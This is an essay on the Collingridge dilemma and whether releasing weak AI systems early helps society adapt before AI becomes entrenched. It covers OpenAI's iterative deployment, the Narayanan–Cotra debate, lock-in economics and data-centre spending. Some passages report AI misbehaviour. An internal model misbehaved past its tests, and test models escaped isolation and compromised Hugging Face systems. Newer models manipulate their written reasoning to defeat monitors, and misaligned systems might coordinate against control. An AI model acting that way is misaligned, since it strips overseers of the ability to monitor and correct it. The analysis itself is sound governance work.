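# The Collingridge dilemma and the timing of society's adaptation to AI

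## The dilemma and the question it poses about AI

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem of timing in how societies govern technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a researcher in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and people who assess new technologies have relied on it since.

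Writers on artificial intelligence have also discussed the dilemma, which is complicated by the way AI companies release increasingly capable systems to the public. People live with weak systems while engineers are still designing strong ones. This may show society the harms early enough to address them, or offices, schools and whole industries may settle into using AI before anyone acts on the lessons of the early systems.

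### The two halves of the dilemma

Collingridge wrote that attempts to control a technology are difficult and fairly often hopeless. In the early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify interfering, and by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design of cars or the way people used them, but nobody could have foreseen the dirty air, the lead in petrol, the drain on oil reserves or the changes in social life. Today everyone can see those effects, but they are very hard to get rid of.

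Collingridge wrote a separate book about nuclear power in 1983. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that lead pollution interested him because one scientist, Kehoe, so dominated research on lead in the environment in the 1930s that his findings came to determine the accepted limit for safe exposure. That limit was wrong, so knowledge can come late even when someone is looking for it.

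To avoid a harm, people have to know that a technology causes or will cause it, and they have to be able to change the technology. The knowledge problem is that nobody can know a technology's effects well enough before it is widely used. The control problem is that change is hard once people and institutions depend on the technology. Solving either problem would be enough. A society with good foresight could fix a technology while that was still easy. If it could instead correct the technology quickly and easily at every stage, it would not need foresight and could deal with harm once it appeared.

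Collingridge gave up on foresight. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can never finally justify their beliefs and can only find and remove errors. Much of decision theory assumes that a planner can list the possible outcomes of a choice, attach a probability to each, and then pick the option with the best expected result. Collingridge thought that planners facing a new technology cannot even complete the list. He called this deciding under ignorance and thought better forecasting could not overcome it, which left him with the control problem.

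### What makes a decision easy to correct

The control problem arises from entrenchment, which means that people have adjusted other things to a technology, so changing it requires changing those things too. Changing the car today, for example, would also mean changing roads, fuel supply and where people live. Genus and Stirling add that competition can make the problem worse when rivals all improve one version of a technology and nobody explores another.

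Since some decisions about technology will turn out wrong, Collingridge wanted decisions that people can put right. He called a decision corrigible when people can find a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and the damage is small and easy to undo. Finding mistakes takes monitoring, by which he meant continuous "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". AI safety researchers use "corrigible" differently, to describe an AI system that accepts correction from its operators.

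Several narrower measures are related to it. Control cost is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. Response time is how long the remedy takes to work after people find the mistake. Flexibility means keeping options open, so that a society never relies on one technology alone. A decision is insensitive to error when people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly and the result is nearly as good as if they had chosen correctly.

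Electricity supply, one of Collingridge's subjects, shows how the measures work. In a simple example with invented figures, a country's demand has grown by one gigawatt a year, and planners expect that to continue. If they rely on a few large power stations that take ten years to build, they must keep ten gigawatts under construction at all times. If they rely on many small plants that take two years, they need only two gigawatts under construction. Growth in demand then unexpectedly falls by half.

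The planners with the large stations have ten gigawatts on the way and need only five of them over the next decade. If they finish everything, demand will take twenty years to catch up. If they cancel half, they write off what they have already spent on those stations, which is a large part of their control cost. The planners with the small plants have two gigawatts on the way and need one of them in the next two years. They stop ordering, and demand catches up in four years. Their control cost is almost nothing, and their final bill is close to what it would have been with a perfect forecast, which is what insensitivity to error means.

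Response time matters more if demand suddenly grows faster than forecast. The country that builds large stations then waits ten years for extra power, while the country that builds small ones waits two. Small stations also offer more flexibility, because each order is a chance to choose another fuel or design. Large stations commit the country to one design and its specialised infrastructure. Grid lines, fuel contracts and the training of engineers are then adapted to those stations, which entrenches the choice.

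All this assumes that the planners notice their mistake. Collingridge doubted that they would, because of what he called the hedging circle. Planners think a shortage is the more expensive error, so they forecast high demand and build enough capacity to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. To planners who reason this way, another large station always seems safer than small local plants or saving energy. Entrenchment can therefore worsen the knowledge problem as well as the control problem, because people's adjustments remove the evidence of the error.

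None of this comes free. Large stations have economies of scale, and if the forecast is right they may well be the better buy. Collingridge admitted that keeping options open is usually expensive. (In one sentence of the 1980 book he seems to use "control costs" for this price, which people pay in advance. It is a different sum from the cost of a remedy.)

Croy thinks the admission weakens Collingridge's argument more than Collingridge realised. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody had the means to do it or the foresight to want to. So a developer who is told that the most corrigible path is best still doesn't know how much to spend on corrigibility. The mistakes it would help correct might turn out to be trivial or rare. And when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, it may be reasonable to accept a less flexible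 path. Collingridge defended his view in a 1982 book by arguing that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing anything about the surroundings it will meet. Croy replies that people want a technology's benefits to exceed its costs, and that both depend on the surroundings.

Collingridge and Croy each seem to be partly right. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A planner can see all of these in a design before anyone knows which mistake will occur, and so can rank two designs by how easily people could correct them. But judging how much the easier correction is worth requires some prediction, as Croy says.

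Croy also argues that foresight comes in degrees, which matters a good deal for AI. People could predict little about the car in 1908, but in 1990 they could predict quite a lot about the electric car, because they had lived with cars for most of a century. Genus and Stirling find that Collingridge had a similar idea. He thought the knowledge a society needs to avoid big mistakes may be about a whole class of similar decisions, and that it can have this knowledge before it knows how the particular technology will work out.

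### How writers on AI use the dilemma

Genus and Stirling reviewed the literature on responsible innovation, a movement among scholars and research funders to bring public values into research early. They found that writers in the field cited the dilemma constantly but engaged much less with Collingridge's answers to it. The more detailed accounts discussed corrigibility but left out most of his other ideas, including insensitivity to error, the hedging circle, the dogmatism of experts and the penalties of large scale.

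Recent papers on AI do much the same. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) gives the dilemma one sentence before moving on to the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to fall behind technology. *The Moral Check* (2026) cites Genus and Stirling alongside Collingridge, but still presents the dilemma as two halves with no answer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), an AI safety textbook chapter, covers the dilemma only in a short optional note that ends with the difficulty of late control.

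Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) go further in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. They point out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable, and they credit him with wanting "proactive governance mechanisms that adapt to new evidence". They use the dilemma to defend the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter duties on AI systems in high-risk fields such as hiring and health care, as a way of acting early enough to prevent harm. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) similarly argues that governments should build the capacity to deal with AI systems that might one day be conscious before there is proof that any are.

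*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a serious argument for acting early by comparison with a pandemic, where closing a border on thin evidence can work, but may be too late once the evidence is good and the disease has spread. But Collingridge's reasoning does not favour early rules as such, because an early rule is also a decision made under ignorance and may be a mistake. He would want to know how soon anyone would notice the mistake and how hard it would be to repeal or rewrite the rule. He did not mean the dilemma as a general argument for hurrying, though it becomes one when his remedies are left out.

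Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, describe ways out of the dilemma. Regulators can keep their rules flexible, or researchers can try to predict a technology's effects before it exists. The paper takes the second approach, which Collingridge had rejected, and sets out to make predictions by running experiments on people in simulated futures. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, stays closer to Collingridge's thinking and asks whether evidence of a fault in a public AI system can reach somebody with the power to act on it, and whether a workable alternative still exists after the system is bought. Tran imagines a hospital whose oversight committee can order the suspension of an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way of running the service without it. The control problem remains even though the committee has the knowledge and the authority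 to act.

### A technology that arrives in a series

Cars also improved over the decades, but new AI systems arrive at shorter intervals, and each can do things that the one before it could not do, or could not do reliably. Developers also make new choices about each system before they release it, so what people learn from a system already in use can, in principle, shape another that nobody depends on yet. This can ease Collingridge's dilemma, which is most severe when the technology people learn from is also the one they need to change.

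A weak capability is an AI ability that already has a certain kind of effect, but not yet at the scale or reliability people expect it to reach later. For example, Eguiluz and colleagues recount that a fake audio recording mimicking a candidate's voice spread widely online during the 2023 Slovak election. One clip in one election is minor compared with what cheaper and better voice cloning would allow, but it was enough to introduce voters, journalists and election officials to this kind of deception.

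People who agree that AI arrives as a series of systems disagree about what follows from that. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model in which a society learns about a technology both by advancing it and by waiting. Advancing is risky because it is irreversible, while waiting delays benefits that people are impatient to have. Holding back today preserves the option of stopping later if the news is bad. Yet the paper judges in retrospect that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. That judgement dates from June 2026 and depends on what counts as significant harm. It also cannot settle much about effects that appear only at some higher level of capability.

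Shen says in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that the same rapid succession of versions makes the dilemma worse, as do the opacity of AI systems and their spread across many sectors. The rapid succession probably has this effect because by the time a regulator understands one version, people are using the next. Shen adds that governments also make the dilemma worse, because measures they adopt in the name of national security, such as export controls and data restrictions, distort what countries could learn from one another's rules.

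Both views are mostly about controlling the technology, but a society can also change itself. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as adjusting parts of society to reduce the harm from an AI capability, taking as given which capabilities exist and how they spread. They describe a chain of events: developers create a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Measures that change what developers build or who gets access affect the start of this chain, while adaptation affects the later steps.

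Bernardi and colleagues' running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access to sensitive files. The company can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find, so that the attempt takes more effort. It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who may open the files. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen. The company can do all of this without changing the AI model. Adaptation can come after a harm or in anticipation of one, and it has worked for older technologies. Bernardi and colleagues mention that pedestrian deaths in Britain fell, partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns, even though cars remained entrenched.

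So entrenchment does not rule out adaptation. Adapting can also make society more dependent on AI. A bank that buys an AI filter to catch AI-written fraud has adapted to one harm, but it now has one more system it would struggle to do without.

### What the answer depends on

Early, weak AI can ease the dilemma only if weak systems show the effects that matter. The Slovak recording was a small instance of a harm that could grow. Other harms may never occur on a small scale, or may look harmless until a system crosses some threshold. In those cases, years of experience with weak systems would teach people nothing about the harms or, worse, would reassure them.

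If the effects do show, it matters how quickly people act on what they learn. Somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the AI system, persuade others, and then get a company to change a product, a legislature to pass a law or a few million people to change a habit. Genus and Stirling's account of Kehoe and the lead limit shows that even the first step, noticing the harm, can go wrong.

Meanwhile, society's dependence on AI grows, and how fast it grows matters as much as how fast evidence accumulates. Wide use produces much of the evidence, but it also produces the dependence. A small trial avoids that dependence, but it may miss effects that appear only when millions of people use a system at once.

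A hypothetical example shows how these speeds interact. Suppose a harm becomes apparent one year after a weak system's release, and a remedy takes another three years to put in place. The remedy is ready before the strong version if that version is more than four years away. If developers release a stronger system every year, the remedy for the original arrives with its fourth successor. That remedy may still be useful. A law against impersonating candidates applies whatever software made the recording, whereas a technical fix for one model may be useless for the next. Even with ten years between versions, the lesson could come too late if schools or hospitals reorganised around the weak system within two years and then kept the same arrangements for the strong one.

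## The case that early, weak AI eases the dilemma

Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger AI systems so that developers and society can learn from each one before the next. OpenAI follows this approach, and its reasons are in effect a reply to Collingridge.

The reply has five premises: tests before release cannot reveal every use of a system; a weak system does only limited damage when it fails or someone misuses it; its failures resemble those of stronger systems, so the lessons carry over; institutions learn those lessons in time; and developers then change the next system accordingly.

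### OpenAI's versions of 2023 and 2025

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, the company did not trust plans made without practical experience. It wanted to deploy less powerful systems and learn from them, to minimise cases where humanity would have "one shot to get it right". A gradual transition would give people and governments time to see what was happening, adapt the economy, write regulation and work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

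OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if deployment began to do more harm than good, for example if it helped malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race. It also expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly, and thought developers might have to slow down together to give society time to adapt.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI described AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. It had previously imagined AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, which developers could prepare for only by treating current models with more caution than they seemed to need. If AGI instead arrives through a series of systems, OpenAI wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It added that it might restrict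 riskier systems to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed.

### What tests miss

Good evidence supports the premise about testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone, then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

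This was corrigible in Collingridge's sense, because people were looking for mistakes and could switch the model off before many others depended on it. But OpenAI learned all this without releasing the model, so the episode supports testing a system before release more than it supports releasing it.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objects that gradual public rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). But a company's staff cannot stand in for all its users, so no internal trial would show how millions of schoolchildren use a chatbot for homework, or which frauds criminals invent with one. In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, early adoption often makes sense when regulators learn about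 harms only from real use.

### The dispute over GPT-2

If weak systems do little damage, caution about them can look like wasted effort. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI gives its language model GPT-2 as an example. In February 2019, GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before it drifted into gibberish. Nolan recounts that OpenAI, fearing misuse, withheld the full model and let selected news outlets try a demonstration. Many academics called the fears overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version, then the full model months after that. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI attributes this caution to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

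Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the GPT-2 discussions, objected that none of the caution was based on that belief. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each stage, which he called "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He worried that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone with a concern, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger while the company kept releasing models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought it would be very dangerous to conclude that the company had been stupid about GPT-2 without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake. He quotes what seems to be an earlier wording of the statement, in which OpenAI "didn't release the model". The current text reads "initially didn't release", which is closer to Brundage's account.

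Brundage seems to be right. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody could be sure of that in February 2019. Withholding it was also easier to correct than releasing it. OpenAI could still publish the model whenever it liked, after some months' delay, but nobody can recall a model's files once people have copied them. Staged release has also persisted. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

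### Defences that grow with the models

OpenAI's argument is largely about what developers learn. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is more interested in the defences that everyone else builds. He set out his view in a 2025 exchange with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, under the title *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

Narayanan would assume that every AI model can escape its developers' control and copy itself, and would not let safety depend on this being difficult. He thinks many safety proposals make the world more fragile because they rely on keeping a danger out altogether. If such a measure fails, the danger arrives all at once, and nobody has built up an "immune system" against smaller versions of it. If weak models spread first, people can develop defences and strengthen them as the models improve. For example, a company that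 has spent years blocking clumsy AI-run intrusions has trained staff and software that it can improve when better attacks come.

Narayanan also expected the weak versions to come first, because a travel-booking agent has to learn from its failures on real tasks in real organisations. Collecting that experience takes time, and customers may not want to be test subjects. He thinks this limits how fast AI can develop, and he expects its effects on the wider world to build up over decades.

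Cotra said it would be much safer if he were right and AI needed huge amounts of real-world data, because the main harms would then appear first in smaller forms. But she thought companies might well train their systems on simulations and internal work instead, and use them mostly to speed up AI research, with only enough effort on products to keep investors interested. By the time these companies turned to the outside world, their systems would have abilities that experience with ChatGPT had not prepared anyone for. Hospitals and law firms might adopt AI slowly, but that would offer little protection because criminals would not wait for regulators.

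She also doubted that defenders would keep up. Narayanan's defences rely on AI systems to help contain other AI systems, but if powerful systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend, they might coordinate against human control. Narayanan acknowledged assuming that defence would win and that there would be a clear warning if he was wrong, but he did not really answer the point about coordination.

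He thought that if no warnings came, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things. He wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the one that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran for two years until 2016 and never repeated. If attackers gained ground as AI improved, he would take that as a sign that there might be a level of capability at which to slow development. He would also change his views substantially if outsiders could see that AI systems inside the companies were leading teams and moving large sums of money. He and Cotra both supported transparency rules that would let outsiders see this and so help settle their disagreement.

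When Cotra asked Narayanan why he expected so much warning, he said that progress was probably continuous by default and that well-designed research could make it more continuous. He also said that if progress weren't continuous, the case for costly preparations would have the same structure as a case for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. The alien comparison is a fair criticism of how people argue for policy, but it isn't evidence that a warning will come.

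In the exchange, Narayanan considered an imaginary randomised trial showing that AI could talk ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. He hoped that earlier tests would show the danger approaching, and he would rather tighten the screening of materials than pause AI. Pressed further, he could accept some kind of pause if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the capability from attackers. Cotra replied that people might get this result in 2027 and wish they had restricted open models, which anyone can download and run, in 2025. Narayanan doubted that future risks justified such a restriction, and thought governments would lose legitimacy by imposing it. The restriction faces Collingridge's dilemma because it would work only if governments imposed it before they had the evidence to justify it.

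### Whether lessons carry over

Society's experience with early AI is of little use if later systems are very different. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little between them. He thought some of OpenAI's systems might differ significantly from what it had deployed before, and the company had not convinced him otherwise. OpenAI partly conceded the point in its 2025 statement, which describes insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

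Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *An Alien Mind*, writing that the company has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which is how an AI system carries what it learned in training into unfamiliar situations. Stronger systems face more such situations, and it can be hard to be sure how they will act. The company's main method of checking its models is to read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer. This method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without written reasoning and are better at manipulating what they write. Narayanan's argument requires defences to grow stronger as models improve, but this one, developed on early reasoning models, is getting weaker.

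Other defences carry over more easily because they don't depend on how a model behaves. A company that screens DNA orders can catch a dangerous one whichever chatbot helped the customer write it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for a California bill requiring such screening. Narayanan preferred this sort of measure to a pause. Experience with weak AI can show people where to put such defences, even if the next model works quite differently.

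### Small steps and long waits

The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), pointed out that OpenAI's argument, as written, does not support going fast. A company that believed the argument would release one system, then wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned everything they could before releasing another. Instead, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months, although Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had adapted to any of them.

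The small steps Trager wants are hard to combine with the long waits Alexander wants, because the size of a step is the speed of development multiplied by the time between releases. Suppose AI capability grows by twelve units a year on some invented scale. A developer who releases a system every month takes steps of one unit, but society has only a month to adjust to each. Releasing a system every two years gives society two years to adjust, but to a step of twenty-four units. One-unit steps two years apart are possible only if development slows to half a unit a year. More frequent releases make each surprise smaller, but people still have to absorb twelve units of change every year.

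The argument for iterative deployment raises a question about the pace of development. Alexander complained that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", because they attract money and research that bring dangerous systems closer. Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2043 to 2031. He suspected they had overreacted, but if they were right, researchers had eight years instead of twenty to learn how to control such systems.

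He then tried to reconstruct why OpenAI might hurry anyway. One possible reason is that a responsible company with a two-year lead should save it until just before dangerous systems appear. Slowing down would be more useful then than now, when researchers have only weak systems to study. Another possible reason is that if researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms early, later progress will depend on buying enormous computers, which is slow and easy to notice. The world would then have more time with AI slightly smarter than people before it had to deal with much smarter AI. Finally, faster progress now might cause an early, frightening accident that would unite governments while there was still time to act.

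Alexander doubted all three. Rivals had caught up with OpenAI within months, so it had little lead to save. The safety researchers he knew already had as much work as they could handle on existing systems. Each plan also required companies and governments to behave well later, when they would have to give up the most to do so.

### OpenAI's position in late 2026

Some of that later behaviour is now on record. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that works by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety rules class as critical. OpenAI's *Democratic governance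 of frontier AI, part II* describes an earlier accident during internal tests, in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The damage came from testing inside OpenAI, so a careful release could not have prevented it.

In September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, warned that time was running out to establish safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions responsible for governing it. He also said OpenAI had changed its mind about some California bills after a "recent jump in capabilities". A jump fits poorly with OpenAI's case for deployment, which rests on continuous progress. Later that month OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*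 proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not specify what that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

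OpenAI reaffirmed its support for iterative deployment in its July account of the long-running model. It wants governments to make policy the same way, with rules now and stronger ones as they learn. But its view of slowing down has changed. In 2023 it treated slowing down as a step for future critical junctures. By late 2026 it wanted the decision about whether development could continue at all to depend on evidence of safety, which is closer to Alexander's sequence of releases and waits.

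The waits are short, though. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, put off training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks may be enough for engineers to find a fault, but no legislature or school system adapts in that time. The record gives some support to the hope that companies would slow down after a scare, but much less to the hope that they were far enough ahead to slow down for years. OpenAI said its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

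### Which premises the argument needs

The argument can use weaker versions of some of OpenAI's premises. If tests improved a great deal, developers would learn less from deployment, but people would still need experience of AI to decide what they want from it. Even when a system is no longer weak, a developer can limit damage by restricting access, as long as the restrictions work. If a developer ignores a lesson, a bank or a government may still act on it.

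The argument requires at least some lessons from weak AI to carry over to stronger systems. Otherwise, early release would teach people only about systems that will soon be obsolete. Lessons about fraud and faked recordings do carry over, because both keep roughly the same form as AI improves. Lessons are least likely to carry over to systems that can deceive the people monitoring them, because weak systems do this badly or not at all.

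The argument also depends on institutions learning in time. This requires, in part, a long enough adaptation buffer, which is the time between knowing that a capability is coming and its becoming widely available. If institutions take longer than that to respond, early release gives people knowledge they cannot use, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. OpenAI hoped in 2023 that society and AI would "co-evolve", but co-evolution makes this condition harder to meet, because each adjustment society makes to an AI system entrenches it further.

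## The case that AI becomes entrenched before its lessons are used

People who doubt that early release helps can accept nearly everything OpenAI says about learning from weak systems. They worry that while regulators study the first AI systems, companies reorganise their offices around them, customers form habits, and investors put in money they expect to get back. This leaves much more to change by the time anyone knows what changes are needed.

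### How a technology becomes hard to change

AI becomes entrenched through ordinary decisions, most of them sensible for the people who make them. Suppose an insurance company buys an AI system that drafts decisions on claims. The company converts its records into a form the system can read and rewrites its procedures to match. Economists call this spending complementary investment, because what it buys is worth much less without the system. Experienced staff get used to checking drafts, and new staff never learn to assess a claim from scratch. After two years the company could still cancel the software in a day, but it would then have to rebuild everything it had adjusted.

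Other companies' choices can also entrench a technology. A technology has increasing returns when each new user makes it more attractive to the next. This can happen because its makers improve it with experience, or because users benefit directly from one another. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The more connecting railways use a gauge, the more a railway gains from choosing it. If AI agents improve mainly by failing at real tasks in real organisations, as Narayanan expects, they have increasing returns too, and the developer with the most customers will tend to pull ahead.

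*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), models people who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but their choices also depend on how many people have already chosen each.

In an invented example, a person who prefers technology A values it at 10 and B at 6, a person who prefers B does the reverse, and each earlier user of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first everyone chooses the technology they prefer, but because people arrive in random order, one technology eventually gets five users ahead, after twenty-five arrivals on average. If that technology is A, even a newcomer who prefers B now values A at 1 more than B and chooses A, as does everyone after that. As *Arthur's model of competing technologies with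 increasing returns* explains, the order of arrival influences the outcome, so the same people could have ended up with the other technology if they had arrived in a different order.

The example also shows why waiting makes correction expensive. Suppose a government learns that A is harmful and offers to pay newcomers to choose B. When A leads by five users, any payment above 1 will win over those who prefer B. When A leads by a hundred, the payment must exceed 96. The cost of control has risen almost a hundredfold, although the technology is the same. Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies may not easily undo such a lock-in, and that expectations can make it worse, since anyone who expects A to win has a reason to join early. In an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he found that the overall result can be inefficient even when every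 individual chooses rationally.

The model has limits as a guide to AI. If an extra user adds nothing to a technology's value, people keep following their own tastes and this kind of lock-in never happens. Nobody in the model can refuse both A and B, so it is more useful for understanding how one kind of AI might crowd out another than whether a society could give up AI.

Finally, people who profit from a technology organise to defend it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on managing environmental and safety risks, explains why they start with an advantage. An innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and concrete and to go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone. The insurer's managers know how much the AI system saved them this quarter, but customers whose claims it wrongly refused don't know one another and may not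 know that software was involved.

Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, adds that people may lose the ability to imagine alternatives. For example, antibiotics have saved many lives, but they also ended interest in treating infections with bacteriophages, viruses that attack bacteria, and hospitals now have drug-resistant infections. Kuilman leaves open whether pursuing bacteriophage treatment would have been better.

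Kuilman also thinks AI becomes entrenched in months or a year, unlike infrastructure that takes decades to build, and points to how quickly ChatGPT changed the workplace. The thesis gives no data for this, and a tool can be adopted quickly without becoming entrenched. An office that took up a tool in a month can probably drop it just as quickly if it has adjusted nothing else. The contrast with infrastructure holds for people who use a chatbot, since they don't have to build anything, but not for the company that runs it, which has to build a great deal.

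### Competition, experts and scale

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge saw further obstacles to changing course. One is competition, which he thought could narrow the options, whether it was between firms or between countries.

Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that the fear of losing a competitive advantage pushes organisations to adopt AI systems that nobody can yet reliably control. They compare this with the age of steam, when industrialists argued that innovation moved too fast for safety rules to stay relevant. Deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s.

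Collingridge also distrusted experts who had committed themselves to one path. Large organisations and governments pay for much technical expertise, and he thought the experts they hired tended to be too optimistic and to neglect the human side of a technology. Secrecy and weak outside scrutiny made this worse. The concern is reasonable for AI, because developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't. But not all of these experts defend the path they are on. Pachocki, the chief scientist of a leading developer, has publicly warned about the pace of scaling.

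The remaining obstacle is scale. Collingridge looked for its warning signs, such as long lead times and heavy capital spending, in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

By these measures, AI looks very different to its customers and its suppliers. A customer can cancel a subscription next month, but for the companies that supply it, AI is one of the most capital-intensive projects in the world. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they had planned in January.

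Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what it will cost to correct a mistake, because people lose less if they have to abandon them. Data centres have high fixed costs, and a company that has spent $200 billion on them will resist any rule that leaves them half empty.

Still, a data centre is more flexible than a nuclear power station, because the same chips can run a safer model as easily as a dangerous one. These companies' spending therefore commits them to heavy use of AI much more than to any particular design. Delays may also be pushing builders towards more flexible methods. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that developers facing local opposition and shortages of labour and equipment are turning to flexibility and to alternative technologies they once thought too unwieldy.

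### The hedging circle, from power stations to data centres

Large investments can also create the demand that seems to justify them. This is Collingridge's hedging circle. In another invented example, a country uses 100 units of electricity a year. Its planners expect growth of 7% a year and build enough power stations to supply 140 units in five years' time. Without the new stations, demand would have reached only 110.

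The stations cost nearly as much idle as running, so the power company sells its spare electricity cheaply and promotes electric heating. Families install heaters, factories buy electric furnaces, and demand reaches 135. The planners see that their forecast was nearly right and use 7% again. Nobody notices that 25 of those units of demand exist because the stations were built. The families with electric heaters now need the power, so a shortage would hurt more than before, which gives the planners another reason to build too much.

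High forecasts of electricity demand narrowed people's choices in the 1970s. Forecasters expected demand to grow by 6% or 7% a year, which would multiply it four to five times over 25 years. A writer on green technology told Grist that anyone who believed in that much growth could really consider only one option, a huge nuclear programme that included breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use.

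But the forecasts were not always self-fulfilling. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, the US Energy Information Administration expected the country to have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had 98. A forecast can create demand only if somebody builds the capacity and people want its output at a price that keeps it running.

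In the AI version, companies would build enough data centres for the highest plausible demand, because they think losing customers to a rival is worse than having too much capacity. If chips then stood idle, the companies would cut prices and add AI to products whether or not users asked for it. Offices and schools would adjust, use would rise, and the demand forecast would look correct.

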